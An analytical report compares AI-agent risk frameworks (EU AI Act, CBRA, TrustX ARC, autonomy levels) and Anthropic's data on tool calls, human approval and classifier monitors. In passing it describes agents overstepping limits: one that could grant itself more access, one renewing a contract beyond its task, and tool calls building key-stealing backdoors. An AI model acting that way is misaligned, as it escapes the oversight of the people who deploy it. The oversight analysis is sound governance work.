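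Under Annex III, a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses listed for that area. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a harmful use that isn't listed is not covered until the Commission formally adds it. The class can also depend on the information a system uses. An agent that assigns jobs to employees based on their location or whether they have a forklift permit is not covered by Annex III, but one that uses their response times or performance ratings is.

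High-risk uses are legal, but providers have to meet requirements that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Human oversight does not lower the class. A reviewer who catches errors reduces the expected loss but doesn't change the intended purpose, which the European Commission considers the "only relevant determinant" for a use in Annex III. If adding a reviewer did take a system out of the high-risk tier, a provider could avoid the rules on oversight by adding someone who approved everything.

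The transparency duties in Article 50, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026, are below the high-risk tier. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, which must display a notice at the start that the customer is dealing with an AI system. The duty doesn't apply to a tool that only assists a human representative who gives the final answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Most AI systems belong to the remaining tier, "minimal risk", for which the Act has no comparable requirements.

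### How the exemptions sort tasks

Within the uses in Annex III, the Act sorts systems by the type of task. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system out of the high-risk tier if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a manager's promotion report
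- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing the documents

The reasoning behind all four conditions is that such tasks do not materially influence the decision. Meeting one condition is enough. The European Commission adds no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, and the provider never has to estimate a probability.

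In the Commission's examples, systems are exempt when they organise information without evaluating it. A system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for is exempt, but if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", its task is no longer a narrow procedural one. A system that shows an official the general rules on a benefit is exempt unless it also recommends what to do about a particular claim.

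None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A system that compares recruiters' past decisions with company policy could be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. But profiling doesn't add new uses to Annex III, so a shop's system isn't high-risk just because it profiles customers to detect refund fraud.

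The European Commission applies these rules to individual steps in recruitment:

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Putting information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without affecting who gets the job |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt | It is purely logistical |
| Checking an applicant's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | The result is "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem |
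| Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Exempt | It doesn't affect current applicants |
| Scoring applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | High-risk | It evaluates applicants |
| Searching online profiles to produce a shortlist | High-risk | It affects who the recruiter considers |
| Running background checks that produce risk scores | High-risk | It profiles applicants and influences who advances |

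An employer could use this table as a delegation policy, giving the first four steps to an agent with light safeguards and keeping the last three for people or a system that meets the high-risk requirements. The weak point is that the provider decides whether its own system is exempt. The provider must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database, and the authorities can overrule its decision.

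### Agents as whole systems

The European Commission does not let providers avoid the high-risk tier simply by splitting an agent into modules. In a hiring agent, for example, one module might extract data from CVs, another might compare the data with the job description, and a third might rank the results. Each module might seem to perform only a narrow procedural task, but if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person in a listed use, they count as one system and none keeps its exemption. The Commission explicitly extends this rule to "agentic AI systems" that work through linked actions. Modules can stay exempt if they are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision, as with an interview scheduler that passes nothing to the ranking module.

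The Commission's approach is the opposite of AURA's, which scores each action. An assessor who reviewed the hiring agent's tool calls one at a time might find only file reads and database entries, none of which looks like a decision about anyone's career.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, write that the AI Act fails to consider agents because it came out before they were common. (Their framework shares only its acronym with the one by Khoo and colleagues.) The criticism is partly right, because the Act has no class for agents as such. An agent with broad permissions therefore faces no high-risk duties if its use isn't on the list. But the draft guidelines, published two months before the TrustX paper, apply the Act's existing classes to agents.

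The Commission could still change its reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. In its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

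### The three tasks under the AI Act

| Task | Use in Annex III | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Recruitment and selection | High-risk |
| Refund | None | Transparency duties, because the agent deals with customers |
| Access | Normally none | Minimal risk |

The hiring task is the clearest case, because the European Commission describes almost the same system, in which a tool ranks applicants for recruiters, who can review and override the ranking. It is high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the recruiter's decision. The agent doesn't have to make the decision, as long as it appreciably influences the outcome. Ranking people also involves evaluating them, so none of the exemptions fits.

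The refund task is closest to the part of Annex III on essential services, which covers eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls, but not a shop's refunds. Raising the limit from $500 to $50,000 would multiply the possible loss by 100 without changing the class. An agent that decided for a public authority whether to reclaim an essential benefit from someone would be high-risk even if the sum were $20. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people who depend on a benefit, but it doesn't help a company protect its own money.

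The access task could be high-risk only if the agent were a safety component of critical infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. Under the European Commission's narrow reading, the operator must be one that an EU country has identified as critical, and the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system used solely for cybersecurity doesn't qualify. In a cloud computing centre, for example, an AI system that controls the fire alarms is high-risk, but one that helps detect unauthorised logins is not. The access agent controls who can enter live systems, so it would normally stay outside the high-risk tier even at a critical cloud company.

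The Commission also excludes components that only prevent damage by third parties, and an intruder whom the access agent lets in by mistake would be a third party. The task whose worst failure costs the company $1 million therefore gets the lightest class of the three. A company that used the Act as its whole delegation policy would put stronger safeguards on ranking CVs than on changing the rules for its live systems. The Act's risk classes concern health, safety and fundamental rights, and it was not written to be a company's delegation policy.

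The boundary of "safety component" is also unclear. The European Commission includes AI that detects when worn parts need replacing, if a missed repair could directly lead to physical harm. But its examples of systems outside the high-risk tier include predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines, partly because other safety measures would still work without it. Such backups can therefore keep an infrastructure system out of the tier, which a recruiter's review can't do for a hiring system.

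### When the high-risk duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give providers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The new dates are fixed, however, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension if the remaining standards are late.

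A company that puts its hiring agent into service before December 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties for longer, because they apply to existing systems only after a significant change in design. Relying on this is risky for an agent, since a company that keeps replacing the underlying model or adding tools could make such a change without meaning to. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

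### High-impact AI, Canada's questionnaire and bank models

The White House's Office of Management and Budget defined a comparable category for US federal agencies, "high-impact AI", in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact. Unlike Annex III, this list is not exhaustive, because a use that isn't on it can still meet the general definition. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure without requiring a "safety component", so an agency's access agent could qualify more easily than a company's would under the EU Act. However, officials have to judge what counts as a "significant effect". The memorandum applies only to federal agencies.

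Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to place automated systems in one of four levels. Officials answer questions about the system, the decision it supports, the data and the people it affects. The answers earn points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human final decision. If the answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the system's score falls by 15%. A score of 58% would then become 49.3%, and the system would move from Level III to Level II. Planned safeguards can therefore lower a system's level and reduce its compulsory requirements. The European Commission refuses to allow human oversight to have this effect.

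US bank regulators left agents out of their latest guidance on models, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026. Liu and colleagues correctly report that it doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the sentence that excludes both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Liu and colleagues say the same of the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, but this is implausible because that guidance dates from 2011, long before banks had such systems.

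The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the regulators' general expectations about risk management still apply to agents despite the exclusion, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance itself sets no enforceable standards. A bank that wants to rate a refund agent still has to find its own method, because the guidance's scope depends on the technology and not on the purpose. The guidance could cover a conventional statistical model but not an agent that did the same job.

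### Agents with many purposes

A general-purpose office agent might both issue refunds and rank job applicants, so it has no single purpose to classify. One option is to classify each use by what the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, intends it to do. This works for internal ratings, where a company can rate the refund and hiring tasks separately even if the same agent does both.

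Under the AI Act, however, an agent's risk class depends first on what the provider intends. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude a use such as assessing job applicants if the provider's own examples show recruiters using the agent that way. This closes a loophole, but it can also be too broad, because a general-purpose agent could be high-risk even when a particular customer bought it only to pay refunds.

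The deployer's intentions matter when they differ from the provider's. A company that buys an agent sold for customer service and uses it to rank job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose and can take on the provider's legal duties. This answers the objection in principle, but the change may be one sentence that a recruiter types into a chat window, and nobody responsible for compliance may hear of it.

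This reply is weaker when the agent chooses steps that nobody specified. Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear a backlog of emails, and the agent ranks the job applications among them by how promising they look. Neither the provider nor the employee intended to use AI for recruitment, but applicants ranked low could lose just as much as if that had been the intention. The company could have prevented this by keeping the agent out of the recruitment mailbox, but it would have had to consider the agent's permissions as well as its purpose.

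## Scoring what the system is able to do

Several frameworks rate an agent by what it is able to do. An agent that can't open the recruitment mailbox, for example, can't rank the applications inside, whatever the provider or the employee intended. Assessors score an agent's autonomy, its permissions and its impact radius, which is how many people, systems or records one failure can reach.

### The case for scoring capabilities

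Much of the information needed to score what a system can do is already in its settings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) tells assessors to rate permissions by listing the identities and credentials an agent uses and then checking what those can actually reach. Software can do part of this work. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment*, the documentation for a security product, describes ratings from low to critical that depend on an agent's tools, model, authentication and usage, among other things. An engineer can check today whether the agent is able to delete a rule, whereas an error rate for the access task might take decades to establish.

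Permissions also limit some losses without anyone having to estimate a probability. If the payment system rejects refunds above $500, the agent can't issue a $5,000 refund, even if it misreads a policy or a fraudster tricks it. The Cloud Security Alliance asks assessors for the worst that could happen if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it, on the grounds that threats keep changing while the potential impact of a failure stays the same. This approach is appealing for the access task, where the dollar estimate depended heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

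Engineers can also lower a capability score by changing the system, whereas they can't directly set the probability of a disastrous access change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) suggests removing tools, making credentials expire sooner, and requiring extra approval for sensitive actions. Adding a reviewer to a hiring system lowers its capability score but doesn't change its risk class under the AI Act.

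However, this ceiling holds only while the agent's permissions stay the same. The argument is therefore weakest for the access task, where it is most needed, because an agent that edits access rules might be able to grant itself more access. Its current settings may understate what it could do later.

An agent can also cause harm through a person who acts on its output. The hiring agent may only be able to read applications and write a list, but a recruiter who trusts the list can reject someone because of it. Permissions also don't show how an agent uses them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Posture Management* calls permissions alone "an incomplete picture" and recommends also looking at the data that agents actually read, write and pass on.

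### The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, released the Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) in November 2025. A council of chief information security officers developed the method, which multiplies four ratings:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact radius.

| Factor | Low rating | High rating |
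|---|---|---|
| Criticality | The system supports convenience features or non-essential analysis | Revenue, safety, security or legal compliance depends on the system |
| Autonomy | The system makes recommendations that a person reviews | The system chains tools, launches jobs or other agents, or adjusts its own prompts |
| Permissions | The system can only read a narrow range of non-sensitive data | The system can write to live systems, change policies or impersonate users |
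| Impact radius | Isolation, rate limits and easy rollback contain any single failure | Bad changes spread quickly and are difficult to undo |

Criticality is an exception because assessors cannot read its score from the configuration. They have to find out what the business would lose if the system were unavailable, wrong or hostile. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests evidence such as process maps, revenue figures and recovery time requirements.

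None of the four factors is likelihood, so by Kaplan and Garrick's definitions the score is closer to a measure of hazard than of risk. It isn't purely a measure of hazard, because safeguards lower it. An assessor gives a lower autonomy rating if sensitive actions need extra approval, and a lower impact rating if the company can easily roll back a bad change. The score therefore lies between inherent and residual risk. It reflects the controls around the model but not how often the model makes mistakes, so replacing the refund agent's model with one that made half as many errors would leave the score unchanged. Khoo and colleagues' framework also starts from capabilities, but it does rate likelihood.

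The factors also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact radius as the maximum plausible harm from one adverse scenario, given the autonomy and permissions the organisation has granted. Withdrawing one permission can therefore lower two ratings, so the score may fall faster than the potential harm.

A system's tier (low, medium or high) determines how much of the AI Controls Matrix applies to it. The matrix is the same organisation's catalogue of more than 240 safeguards in 18 areas. In one illustration, a company applies 150 of them to a medium-risk system and all of them to a high-risk one.

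The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to score a system again when they renew a contract and after any significant change. It also tells them to record the four ratings along with the total, because systems with the same total can need different safeguards. For example, a total of 12 could describe an unsupervised agent in a fairly minor role (2 × 3 × 2 × 1) or a closely supervised agent in a vital one (3 × 1 × 2 × 2). Adding an approval step would help with the first but not the second, which already has one.

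### The example that scores 48

The paper's example of a high-risk system is similar to the access task: an agent that can change identity and access policies in live systems. The Cloud Security Alliance rates it 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permissions and 3 for impact radius, and gives a total of 48. The product of those ratings is actually 54, and correcting any single rating would not make it 48.

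The scale is unclear too. The text refers to a "five-point anchor scale", but the scoring key has only three values, 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high). With that key, a total of 48 is impossible, because 48 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and each of the four ratings can supply only one of those five factors.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* describes the CBRA differently, with ratings from 1 to 4 and totals from 1 to 256, where 1–6 is low risk, 7–24 is medium and 25 or more is high. The web edition of the CBRA paper contains neither that scale nor those cut-offs. A four-point scale would make the printed total of 48 possible, for example as 3 × 2 × 4 × 2, so that total may be left over from an earlier draft, but this is a guess. The Cloud Security Alliance had already used 48 in its October preview of the paper.

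The example is clearly meant to be high-risk, and a total of 54 would not change that. The missing cut-offs are a bigger problem, because a company that calculates a total of 18 can't tell from the paper which tier that total falls in. Gamut's *ACRS*, the documentation for a commercial product with four similar factors, specifies cut-offs. Ratings run from 1 to 3, totals below 9 are low risk, and totals from 37 to the maximum of 81 are high risk. Only two possible totals, 54 and 81, are in the high band, so an agent counts as high-risk only if it is rated 3 on at least three factors and at least 2 on the other.

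### The three tasks under the CBRA

The table below uses the three-value key. The ratings for hiring and refunds are invented for this comparison, and those for the access task come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| Task | Criticality | Autonomy | Permissions | Impact radius | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Refund | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Access | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 48 as printed, 54 if multiplied |

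Hiring is low-risk, refunds are medium and access is high under the cut-offs from both the Delegation Risk Framework and Gamut. The order is reversed under the AI Act, where hiring has the strictest class of the three and access the lightest. The hiring agent scores low because it changes no records and a recruiter makes the decision.

The Cloud Security Alliance rates hiring tools inconsistently. It puts a CV-screening tool in the medium tier because biased results could harm applicants and lead to lawsuits, but staff can correct them in time. Elsewhere in the same paper, it notes that the AI Act lists employment decisions as high-risk and claims that the CBRA flags such uses as high-risk too. The refund task fits the paper's examples better. The paper rates a shop's support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium-risk, since the company might lose money but could recover.

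Some of the ratings in the table are debatable. The hiring agent's rating of 1 for permissions assumes that job applications are not sensitive data. An assessor who considered them sensitive would give a 2, which would double the overall score to 8. A score of 8 is medium under the Delegation Risk Framework's cut-offs but still low under Gamut's.

The refund agent's 1 for impact radius is more doubtful, because it counts only one wrong payment of up to $500. The Cloud Security Alliance asks about the worst plausible scenario and mentions fraudulent approvals at scale, which could cost the company the full $1 million a month. A 3 for impact radius would raise the score to 36, which is high under one set of cut-offs and just below high under the other. A daily limit on total payments would be the obvious way to justify a lower rating. Either change leaves the three tasks in the same order.

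The access task shows how a company could use the score to plan safeguards. If an engineer had to approve every change, the autonomy rating would fall from 2 to 1 and the score from 54 to 27. If the company also limited the agent to a few systems, a permissions rating of 2 would lower the score to 18, which is medium under both sets of cut-offs. If few people depended on those systems, the impact radius might fall to 2 and the score to 12, the same as for refunds. The company can see in advance how each restriction would change the risk rating, which isn't possible with the AI Act's classes.

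However, the score doesn't reflect how much each restriction would reduce the loss. The approval step halves the score whether the engineer catches nine bad changes out of ten or only one.

### Five levels of autonomy

A rating for autonomy needs an agreed scale. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* points out that people use "AI agent" for both a chatbot that suggests replies and a system that changes live code without approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose five levels based on the role of the user, who can be a person or another agent. The refund examples in the table below are invented.

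| Level | Role of the user | How refunds might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk handles each case and asks the agent to find an order or summarise the policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asks for the clerk's advice and responds to feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the clerk only when it is stuck or an action needs approval, such as a refund above $200 |
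| 5 | Observer | The agent pays every refund, and the clerk can only read the log or switch the agent off |

The refund task is at Level 5 if the agent never involves a clerk, or at Level 4 if it asks for help when it can't find an order.

The hiring task is harder to place because its level depends on whether the assessor counts the recruiter's decision as part of the task. If it counts, the agent appears to be at Level 1 or 2, since the recruiter decides whom to interview. If the task is only to rank 200 applications, the agent may do all of it by itself, which would put it much higher.

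Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. They describe how a single research agent, with a fixed model, tools and working environment, could handle the same request at all five levels. At Level 1, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 5, the agent searches, analyses data and writes the report alone. A very capable agent can work at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. If this is right, a company can use a better model without accepting more autonomy.

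They also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning an agent's capacity to act on its intentions, which depends partly on its tools. An agent with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy but low agency. This distinction is close to the one IMDA makes between permissions and autonomy. The CBRA partly mixes IMDA's two categories, because access to tools across several systems raises an agent's autonomy rating and can also raise its permissions rating.

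Autonomy is also hard to judge from an agent's configuration. Feng and colleagues accept that inspecting the agent's code works as a first check, but argue that it misses how the agent and its user interact. They propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the user provides approvals, then advice, and so on, until it reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This test is hard to reconcile with their main claim, because how much help an agent needs depends partly on how capable it is.

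An outside body could then issue an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for editing a database, the certificate would no longer be valid and the developer would have to renew it.

A lower level isn't always much safer. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single, simple approval to do so, and conclude that the risks are similar. They also worry that users of Level 4 agents will start approving actions without thinking, and that agents may not reliably recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. If the refund agent had to ask a clerk to approve every payment above $200, it would move from Level 5 to Level 4, but this wouldn't prevent any losses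 if the clerk approved everything.

### TrustX ARC and the critical dimension

TrustX ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise |
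| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible actions | Irreversible or cascading actions |
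| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of other agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive data | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences from it |
| Data egress paths | Restricted outputs | Data can leave through several tools or external routes |

Most of these are more detailed versions of the CBRA's permissions and impact radius factors. None of them corresponds directly to criticality, the CBRA factor that is hardest to determine from the configuration.

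Liu and colleagues assign risk tiers using thresholds rather than by multiplying the scores. An agent is high-risk if any dimension scores 3 or if it is at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1. Borderline agents at Level 3 or 4 also move up to medium. If several agents work together, the whole system takes the tier of its riskiest member.

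The average never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, and any such score makes the agent at least medium-risk. Liu and colleagues explain that they kept the average to separate low from medium risk, but the highest score already does so.

The example of a decision-support system illustrates the rule. The system answers questions for a person who makes the final decision. Eight of its twelve scores are 1, three are 2 and one is 3, for a total of 17 and an average of 1.42. The 3 is for data sensitivity, because such systems may use regulated medical or financial data. That score puts the system in the top tier, whereas averaging would have obscured the data risk because the other eleven scores are lower. The top tier requires rigorous safeguards, such as validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval.

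One could object that this scoring is too strict. Liu and colleagues rate four of their seven kinds of agent as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Even a code-completion tool is medium-risk, because it remembers the current session and may see internal code. An agent can be rated low-risk only if it has no memory and no access to internal data, which excludes most useful office tools.

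Liu and colleagues reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and that early warnings help developers build in safeguards. This is a good argument against averaging, but it is less convincing as a defence of these particular cut-offs, because it would apply equally well to a framework that reserved the top score for rarer and more dangerous properties. A company that treats nearly every agent as medium or high risk may have little attention left for the most dangerous ones.

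All three example tasks are high-risk under TrustX ARC, although these ratings too are invented for the comparison:

| Task | Dimension with a score of 3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Data sensitivity | Job applications contain personal data that privacy laws regulate |
| Refund | Action authority | The agent executes payments |
| Access | Blast radius | A bad change could affect the whole company and its customers |

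The refund agent's result differs from that of the paper's own transaction agent, which is medium-risk only because of a doubtful score of 1 for action authority. The refund agent would also be high-risk at Level 5. Requiring a clerk to approve large refunds would not lower its tier, because the agent would still execute the payments. To lower its tier, it would have to prepare refunds for a clerk to pay.

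For the hiring task, the equivalent change would be to remove personal data from applications, which might also remove information the recruiter needs. The company could limit the access agent to one team's systems. Engineers can lower a TrustX rating only by eliminating every score of 3, whereas any improvement to a CBRA rating reduces the total.

The three tasks share a tier even though their dangers have little in common, so the list of scores is more informative than the tier. The list shows that hiring needs data protection, refunds need payment controls and access needs containment.

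Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may interpret the dimensions differently and that a rating describes the agent at one moment. They recommend a new assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or setting change.

### A scale for the task instead of the system

The AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS) also uses the highest rating as the overall rating, but it rates the task rather than the system. Bassett, Webb-Davies and Wicks designed it for people who use generative AI in universities and professional work (*Exploring AI in Academic Contexts*, 2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists it in a public catalogue of tools that it neither vets nor endorses (*AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)*).

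An assessor rates the task on three criteria:

| Criterion | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the AI's knowledge | The task uses only material that the user provides | The AI describes the world, but the result is usable even if it is wrong | The result is usable only if the AI is right about the world |
| How someone can check the result | Quickly, with information already at hand | With outside sources but no special expertise | With expertise or an investigation that requires judgement |
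| Consequences of error | Minimal | Errors affect judgements or actions within the task | Errors affect decisions about people, or records relating to them |

Correcting spelling is low-risk, summarising the user's own writing is medium-risk, and describing a law is high-risk. A high-risk task must not go ahead in its current form. The user has to add accountable oversight or safeguards, redesign the task, or do it without AI.

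The scale excludes agents because they introduce further risks, according to both Bassett and colleagues and the OECD page, so none of the three example tasks is strictly within its scope. The hiring task would be in scope if a recruiter pasted CVs into a chatbot and asked for a ranking. It would then be high-risk because errors affect decisions about people, and probably also because judging whether a ranking is right requires expertise. The chatbot would have no permission to act, so it would get low CBRA ratings for autonomy and permissions, but the task would still be high-risk on this scale.

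It would also be useful to ask how someone can check an agent's result. A clerk can check a refund against the order and the returns policy in a minute or two, but only a specialist can tell whether a change to the access rules is safe. The CBRA gives the hiring agent its lowest autonomy rating because a recruiter reviews the ranking, but the review protects applicants only if the recruiter can tell a good ranking from a bad one. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 200 applications cannot know that the agent ranked the best applicant 150th.

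## How AI developers rate tasks and single actions

A reviewer's time is most useful on the few steps of a task that can do real damage. Companies that develop AI agents have published several methods for identifying those steps, including some that work while the agent is running.

### Why one rating per task can be too coarse

If each refund takes four tool calls (two lookups, a payment and a message to the customer), the refund agent makes 8,000 calls a month, half of them lookups. TrustX ARC puts the whole agent in its top tier because it executes payments. A company that rates each call separately can let the lookups run without interruption and have its clerks check only the payments, or only the largest ones.

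A rating made at the moment of the action can also use facts that nobody has in advance. The company knows only that refunds can reach $500 when it rates the task, but by the time the agent is about to pay, the company's software can check the amount, the order and whether the same customer had a refund last week.

An agent may try an action that no one listed in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoice work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the task. A payment limit wouldn't stop the renewal, but checking the action against the assigned task could.

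Rating single actions requires a person or an automated system to judge thousands of calls, and judging each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several.

### Anthropic's study of tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives some idea of how common serious actions are. It covered 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Claude scored each call for risk, and also for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and a high score means it operates independently.

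Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a company required approval only for irreversible actions, an agent with this mix of calls would need approval for about one call in 125.

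The refund agent would have to stop far more often, because it emails a customer for every refund, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. At least a quarter of the agent's calls would count as irreversible. Nearly half the calls in the study came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that a programmer can undo.

The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores:

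| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised "backdoors" that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

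Retrieving a medical record scores twice as high as a cryptocurrency trade even though it changes nothing, so read-only actions are not necessarily harmless. The low score for trades is harder to interpret because Anthropic could not tell whether they were real or simulated. Anthropic also believes that many of the thefts of keys were security tests, so the most alarming cluster in the table may have been largely harmless.

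Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgment. The scores are only comparative, so a company couldn't base a rule on them such as "ask a person at 4 or above".

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The study also leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous task might not appear.

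People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who allow agents more independence, may also give them harder tasks.

### Approval by people and by classifiers

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, but users could let it run without any approvals. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

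Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that legally requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This argument is plausible for software, because programmers can test the result before releasing it, but less convincing for the refund task, where interrupting the agent after the payment is too late to stop it.

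Approval may not be much better, though, because reviewers tire. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Hyrax, a software site, reports that in Anthropic's comparison, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

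The gap is large, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier can allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the user's systems. The classifier can also block harmless actions.

The same users reject 3% of approval prompts and 39% of the agent's plans. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. They may also reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different design. Still, the figures suggest that a company should try asking an engineer to approve one plan before asking for fifty separate approvals.

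### Four questions about a use case

Anthropic's security team also assesses a use as a whole before it allows an agent to start. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, sets out the four questions the team asks. (Jason Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.)

- What untrusted content does the agent read, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter?
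- What actions can the agent take, and on whose behalf?
- How large is the impact radius if the agent goes wrong, measured as scope times severity?
- Can the security team see what the agent does and tell its actions from a user's?

Clinton recommends using the answers to find the conditions under which the company would approve the use. The answers don't add up to a score, and none of the questions requires a probability, although the first bears on how likely an attack is and the fourth on how soon someone would notice.

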